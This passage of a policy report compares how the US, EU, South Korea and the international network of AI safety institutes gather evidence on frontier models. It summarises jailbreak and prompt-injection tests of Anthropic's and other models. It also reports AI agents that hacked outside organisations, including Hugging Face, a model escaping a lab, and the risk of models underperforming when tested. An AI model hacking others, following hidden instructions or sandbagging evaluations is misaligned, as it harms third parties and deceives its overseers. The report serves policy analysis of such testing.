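Under the order, officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but have no duty to publish them or send them to Congress. The order also does not specify what should happen after an alarming result. One clause rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out that the order could not have created one anyway, because it invoked no statute authorising one.

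### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos. On Friday afternoon the department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

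The department's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

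Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, did not think the researchers had got past the safeguards. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*, the researchers gave Fable open-source code containing known and deliberately planted flaws and asked it to "fix this code". They then assembled its answers by hand into scripts for testing the repairs, the kind of work defenders do every day.

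Anthropic also tried the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was the right comparison to make, because withdrawing a model protects people from an attack only if the attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

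The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as much as the flaw. Sacks said that officials had warned the company and that it had refused to fix the problem (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak wasn't serious. On both accounts, the two sides disagreed about how bad the flaw was and had no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

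### What the testers contributed

Anthropic wrote that the US government and AISI had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But AISI was getting closer to one. According to a 9 June post by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, the team got Fable to give malicious answers to single questions within a few hours (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

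This seemed more worrying than Amazon's report because Davies described plainly malicious behaviour. But SiliconANGLE could not establish whether AISI's work had influenced the Commerce Department, and most accounts mention only Amazon.

The American centre's only known contribution, testing Anthropic's safeguards, helped the company. While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

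If the centre really thought this of the old safeguards, its evidence is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model. The centre may have tested the safeguards only after 12 June, or cabinet-level officials may have had other intelligence that they considered more important. The public cannot tell, because the centre's verdict comes from an announcement by the company whose safeguards it tested.

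Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the bill to establish the centre in law.

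Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the intervening weeks as an effort to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is not a technical standard another developer could try to meet. In return for the controls being lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, but Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

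### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The legal basis for the controls was weak too. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the rule the department cited concerns military intelligence work for a few countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain what military use the department had in mind.

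American law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

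Export control is the strongest power the government has used against a frontier model. If a court decided that a chatbot's answer is not an export, the government would have much less to threaten developers with.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but opened it that day only to a small group of partners. The company wrote that the government had asked for the limited release after seeing its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed a broad launch.

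Even less is known about the evidence for this request than about the evidence for the Anthropic decision. No official cited a jailbreak, a test score or an outside report. The centre had an agreement with OpenAI and may well have tested the model, but neither has said publicly that the centre's results led to the restriction. There is also no public record of what changed between 26 June and 8 July.

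The classified tests cannot have been the normal basis for either decision, because their deadline was 1 August. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). OpenAI cooperated, but it did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026).

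Constantin reported that when the government began approving the companies' lists of partners in July, the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it presented the framework to several large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports that they agreed to it and that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered.

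Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the government sent it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The group narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies that join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangements.

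On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the AI framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. The government claims it can withhold the framework as classified information, as information that another law protects, and as part of its internal deliberations.

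The government has the same good reason as AISI to keep its test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold too, but that reason does not apply to the framework's legal basis or its rules for choosing partners. A hospital network that wants early access to protect its computers can't find out how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to join but did not understand how the government selected participants.

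### Whether the system amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had already made the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, helps to decide who gets them first and influences when the public can use them. A company considering whether to refuse to cooperate also has to take into account what happened to Anthropic.

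Conner also worries about abuse. Because the list of trusted partners is secret, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The president could also delay one company's model to help a competitor. Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

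Some of the same criticism came from the other side of politics. A post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order promised voluntary testing but in practice established compulsory approval.

The administration says it is only cooperating with willing companies. The order explicitly rules out licensing, the developers at the August meeting accepted the framework, and OpenAI agreed to the limited release of GPT-5.6. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models. In the administration's account, the export controls were a response to one company's handling of one security problem.

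That account is accurate about the text of the order, but it does not fit well with what happened to GPT-5.6. A company that needs a "green light" from the government before a general release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. Conner's term is less clearly right for smaller developers, since only a small group knows whether the framework covers them. The system is also worse than ordinary licensing in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, and OpenAI could do neither.

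### The evaluations of Chinese models

The centre has been much more open about its tests of Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. It ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on servers it controlled.

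The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The centre also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, some of these agents sent phishing emails or handed over a user's passwords.

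These results are useful to a business choosing a model for its customer service agent, but less useful for stopping criminals, who can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's. The centre's claim that DeepSeek cost more to use rested on a comparison with only one small American model, which cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

The most political test counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is reasonable to measure, but the centre ran no matching test for claims favoured by the US government. Lutnick then used the evaluation to promote American products, and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The method may have been sound, but it is fair to ask whether the centre would have given a result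 favouring DeepSeek the same prominence.

The evaluation gave companies a warning and officials an argument, but it did not itself restrict anyone's use of DeepSeek. By summer 2026, people in Washington were debating whether to ban Chinese models. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argued that the government should instead require safety tests for models from every country. The Fable episode supports this argument, because the Commerce Department withdrew an American model over a capability that Kimi K2.7 also had, while Kimi stayed available.

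### The halt to publication

In 2026 the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had meanwhile urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Some of the centre's findings may be too dangerous to publish, especially if they describe working attacks. AISI has the same problem but still publishes scores and general conclusions, and American officials could do the same. The Associated Press drew a comparison with the federal car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

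The centre's silence makes the government's decisions harder to judge. If the centre had published even a short assessment of Fable in June, Congress could have compared it with Anthropic's account and Amazon's report. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

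### State laws

States have written their own rules, which mostly do not rely on federal tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

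A developer can comply with SB 53 without giving the federal centre a model to test. If the centre does test one, the developer may mention this in its disclosures, but California has no right to see the results. The law covers a broader range of risks than the federal threshold for covered models, including help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, as well as cyberattacks.

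SB 53 has one direct link to federal rules. California's emergency services office can let developers report incidents under a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's rules, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. A secret federal framework would be poorly suited to this, because the state would need to judge its strictness and developers would need to follow it.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a single federal framework based on such laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the main requirements of laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then stop states from imposing their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would also strengthen the testing centre and make it the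 government's main evaluator of frontier models.

This would connect the public disclosure duties in state law with the government's ability to test models. It would also give Congress a stronger reason not to let the centre's results stay secret. SB 53 requires developers to publish their own accounts of the risks. If a federal law replaced that duty with a confidential test, Californians would know less than they do now.

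## How evidence is used under binding law in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act sets out a public procedure for the kind of action the US government took against Anthropic by confidential letter in June. The European Commission must meet certain conditions before it can test a frontier model or order its developer to withdraw it. South Korea also has a law on the most powerful models, but its penalties are far weaker. Neither government had announced any restriction on a frontier model under these laws by early December 2026.

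### From notification to release

Suppose an American company is training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations, five times the threshold above which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Under Article 52, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The only evidence needed at this stage is the company's own count of operations. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Article 54 also requires the company to appoint a representative in the EU.

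Article 55 then requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it describes its risk scenarios, test results and safeguards in a report to the EU AI Office.

The company can release the model without the office's approval. The office can read the report and object to it, but unless the office intervenes, the company decides when the model is safe enough to sell, as in Britain.

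### From an alert to an evaluation

Three months after the release, university researchers show that the model can attack the control systems of European water companies. The developer's report had rated this risk as low.

The researchers' findings could reach the Commission through its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, so a convincing demonstration might be enough. A simple majority of the panel must approve it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can start an inquiry without one, for example after a tip from a whistleblower.

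The Commission would probably request information next. Under Article 91, it can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, but it needs no evidence of wrongdoing. In this case, it might ask for the logs of the developer's own cyber tests to find out how much computing time the model had and whether it was still making progress when the time ran out.

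If the developer's answers are not good enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or the Commission to appoint outside experts to do it. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, without having to show that the developer's documents were inadequate.

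The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers began, sets out what access the testers can have. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and anything else the developer's employees can use. It can make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. These probably include safeguards that block the testers' questions.

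These are better terms than AISI or the American centre can insist on, but the Commission will need people who can use them. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

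### Orders and fines

Suppose the evaluation confirms that the model can attack water systems and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The developer might have to add a filter or restrict who can use the model's cyber abilities.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 sets no specific standard of evidence for this, even though it is the harshest measure, and requires only that measures be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

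The article lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but oddly does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. If a developer has neglected those duties, the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can order specific improvements, though it can still fine the developer for the breach.

If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

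In an emergency, the Commission can act on less evidence. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American withdrawal of Fable 5. A developer might challenge it in court because it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules and not in the articles of the Act on which those rules are based.

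Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a required measure, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

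Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed. If fined, the developer can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court may also increase it. This procedure is much fairer than the American order against Anthropic. It would be too slow for a dangerous model on its own, but the Commission can also order interim measures.

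### How the Code of Practice changes the process

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta has refused. Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as the others, but it has to show that it meets them in some other way.

Christoph reports that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories of the Code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This would probably help a company that had followed the Code and made an honest mistake, but it could hurt one that had promised a particular test and skipped it, because the promise would make negligence easier to prove.

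The Code also makes the evidence easier to use, because signatories describe their risks and tests under the same headings and officials can compare one company's report with another's. Signatories can still receive formal requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, mostly concerns parts of the law other than the Commission's powers over frontier models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's updated text of the Act shows no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, so its powers over frontier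 models began on time.

The amendments gave the AI Office more work. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain the law's purpose, describe a wider role for the office in supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under one recital, the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical experts, but recitals are not binding, and this one leaves funding to the normal budget process. The office could therefore have less time for frontier models, although its powers over them have not changed.

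### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

For a year before August 2026, developers had to follow the rules but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff discuss a company's risk assessments with the company. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

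Voluntary talks did not always get the EU access to models. The IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine its Mythos model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Agence Europe later reported that Anthropic had offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The prospect of being compelled may have influenced Anthropic, though it had other reasons to cooperate with an agency that defends European networks.

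The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. By asking so many companies at once, the office began routine supervision of the industry instead of waiting for one company to fail. Christoph had suggested this approach in May.

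In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. One case was the July attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Both companies had already given the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews story. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

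Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power over a model that escapes from its developer's laboratory before release, even if it does serious damage. But the exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the models that broke into Hugging Face as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The Commission could also argue that the escape is evidence of how well OpenAI controls the models it sells.

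Although the press calls this an investigation, by early December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model, no compulsory evaluation and no fine. The scientific panel had not publicly issued an alert, but according to the Commission it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models and self-improving AI.

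### Staff and outside evaluators

Stan reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Agence Europe gives a similar figure, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety. AISI has more than twice as many technical experts. The European unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and its staff also have to prepare evaluations.

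In 2025 the Commission sought outside help for the office by inviting bids for contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to help assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It can also draw up a standing list of experts for compulsory evaluations, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

In August the AI Office announced a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, to support its testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate is also listed as a member of the panel that is supposed to warn the office independently.

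Christoph thinks the pool of outside evaluators is even smaller than the office's staff. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office could probably run one good evaluation with fewer, but it would struggle to run several while also responding to lawyers from some of the world's richest companies.

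### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The safety duties in Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Under the government's detailed rules, the duties apply only if a system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the science ministry knew of no Korean model that met all these conditions. The duties are therefore likely to fall mainly on foreign companies, the largest of which must appoint a representative in South Korea.

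The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It then submits the results to the science ministry. Officials therefore receive the developer's account of its own work, but the Act does not require the developer to hand over a model for testing.

The national AI Safety Institute can help the ministry assess a submission. If a developer reported only that its model had refused every question about pathogens, the institute's staff could advise the ministry to ask for a better test, but they could not demand a version of the model without safeguards and run the test themselves.

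If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to inspect the company and order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Act sets no fine for failing to assess a model's risks, so the ministry has to notice the failure and issue an order before it can fine the developer.

The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies will not face these fines before January 2027. During that time the ministry planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. A grace period makes sense for small companies that have to learn the Act's other rules, such as labelling AI-generated content. It makes less difference to frontier developers, who could easily afford the fine and would worry more about a public order from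 the ministry.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions |
| Evidence from developers | Notification, documentation and incident reports; a model report under the Code | Results of risk assessment and incident management |
| Official testing | By the AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | No express right to test a model |
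| Strongest order | Withdrawal or recall | Stop or correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Position in December 2026 | Information requests sent; no formal proceedings announced | Grace period for fines |

### Whether legal power has produced better evidence

So far, the public has learned much more from voluntary testing. Between August and December, AISI published its results from Zero Energy, its study of supply-chain attacks and its findings on how hard models are becoming to monitor. The AI Office published no comparable evaluation of a frontier model. The comparison is a little unfair, because regulators usually keep evidence confidential while they decide how to act on it, and AISI had a head start of nearly three years.

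Legal power has given the EU access to a wider range of information. The office could question more than 30 companies at once, including some that might never have invited a government tester. It could also ask how companies contain their models during tests and monitor them after release, which testers cannot find out by giving a model a task. The office could insist on more information when OpenAI and Anthropic supplied too little, whereas AISI could only ask when it lost access to Anthropic's newest model in September.

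The main objection is that developers still produce most of this evidence. Under both laws, the company that wants to sell a model chooses many of the tests, runs them and describes the results. A company could give its model too little computing time and then report that the model failed to build a working cyberattack, which could falsely reassure officials. The Code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer usually chooses them too.

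The EU can fine a company for misleading it, which should make outright lies rare. But officials have to notice that a report is misleading, and they can't easily tell from a document whether the testers tried hard enough. The threat of a fine also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If a model detected that it was being tested and underperformed as a result, its developer could send the Commission a false report without knowing it.

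The AI Office could reduce this problem by repeating a few important tests each year, without telling developers in advance which ones. Developers would then have a reason to be careful with all their tests. Article 92 may not allow purely random checks, because the office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. But the office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and it would have little trouble justifying that after this summer's hacking incidents. South Korea's ministry would probably need a change in the law to do the same.

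## Joint testing and shared methods between countries

A regulator without the staff to repeat a developer's tests could use results from another country's institute. Most governments worry about the same few models, so it seems wasteful for each to test them separately. But a test result depends on many choices the testers made, which a foreign official may not know about.

Suppose AISI reports that a model refused 95 percent of harmful requests, and South Korea's science ministry wants to know whether Koreans can rely on this. If AISI asked in English, the model might refuse less often in Korean. The result could also change with the wording of the requests or with the judge, which is often a second AI model that scores the answers. In a test of what a model can do, the computing limit matters too. The hosting company can also affect the result. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance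 from the institutes' international network, warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

The Korean officials could check all this if they had AISI's questions, settings and logs. But AISI keeps its questions on the most dangerous subjects secret, so for those subjects the officials would have to trust the number AISI reports.

### The International Network

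Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India have similar bodies but are not members.

The Network has since dropped "safety" from its name. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that members discussed this at a meeting in Canada in mid-2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed their own institutes, but some objected. In December, members met in San Diego and the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government announced at the same time that Britain would coordinate the Network, which the United States had led until then.

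The Network can organise joint tests and publish advice on methods, but it can't demand a model from a company, declare a model safe or make a member adopt its advice. It grew out of a statement of intent, not a treaty. Its members also have their own interests. When the Network published its first points of agreement, NIST said that they reflected many of the American centre's existing efforts and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

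### Three joint exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports of the Network's joint exercises to establish what each member did. It found three published exercises, none after July 2025.

| Exercise | Subject | Models | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore |
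| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; cyberattacks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks | Identified only by letters | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which covered safeguards in languages including Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts and had an AI model score the answers. People who checked the scores disagreed with 18.9 percent of them in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. A government that relied on the automatic scores alone could easily have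 drawn the wrong conclusion about either language.

### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the participants cared more about improving their methods than about ranking models.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. In some tasks, the user explicitly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the user meant well but had overlooked a danger, for example by asking the agent to post some tweets when one of them contained a password.

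Participants translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into eight languages. Singapore then ran two agents on 156 tasks in each language. Two other models and people who knew the language judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

On average, human judges found that Model A behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and Model B in about 23 percent. The two AI judges disagreed with them in about 23 and 28 percent of cases and were usually too lenient. The AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The scores for individual languages are rough because each agent tried each task only once. With 156 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, not counting translation mistakes.

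The Farsi results show how a safety score can mislead. When a malicious instruction was hidden in an innocent task, both agents scored as safer in Farsi than in English. An Iranian or Afghan official who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi. The Canadian team suspected that they were just worse at following hidden instructions in that language. They also often failed to use the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

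Some institutes varied the test. France noticed that the instructions asked the AI judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote simpler instructions, added a question about failed tools, and tried them on a different model that it hosted itself. South Korea changed the agent's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on Model A's safety. It also tested models of different sizes and found that the larger ones generally behaved more safely, though one did worse on fraud than its smaller version.

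Small inconsistencies remained even in the joint report. The Canadian section gives Model A's English score as 57 percent, and the French section gives it as 60 percent.

### Hacking tests by three institutes

Britain led the cyber part of the joint testing. AISI, the EU AI Office and the Australian team ran two open models, E and F, with the same starting settings of 10 attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

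The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Model E solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of those in Cybench, a harder benchmark. Two governments that tested Model E's hacking skills on different benchmarks could therefore report very different levels of concern.

Rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall, and neither did removing a single tool. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but the summary of findings reverses the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the short official account, repeats the summary's version, so a tester who read only that account would adjust the wrong model.

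The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of 10 attempts to fail. A search of the logs suggested that problems with the test environment had affected 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. A capable agent could have worked around many of these problems, but the results may still have underestimated both models.

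Doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes. That was useful to know in 2025, but it would be a poor guide for newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still making progress near 100 million tokens. Seah and colleagues sensibly recommended finding the right limit with a comparable model before each new test.

### Taking part and being able to test

Joint exercises spread skills unevenly between countries. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as running a model in any of them. In July 2025, for example, Kenya wrote 10 new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform.

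Adan and colleagues argue that contributing tasks does not enable a country to repeat a test or decide what to test next. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Canada had a role similar to Kenya's, which suggests that money does not fully explain Kenya's role, and the published records don't show whether either country wanted to do more. But the Kenyan government would learn more about fraud in Kenya if its institute could run its own tasks on each new model.

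Smaller groups of countries can follow up on findings from the large exercises. In 2025, Singapore and South Korea saw agents mishandle private data even when nobody was attacking the agents. The two countries then tested for this together in 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee's accounts, and published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

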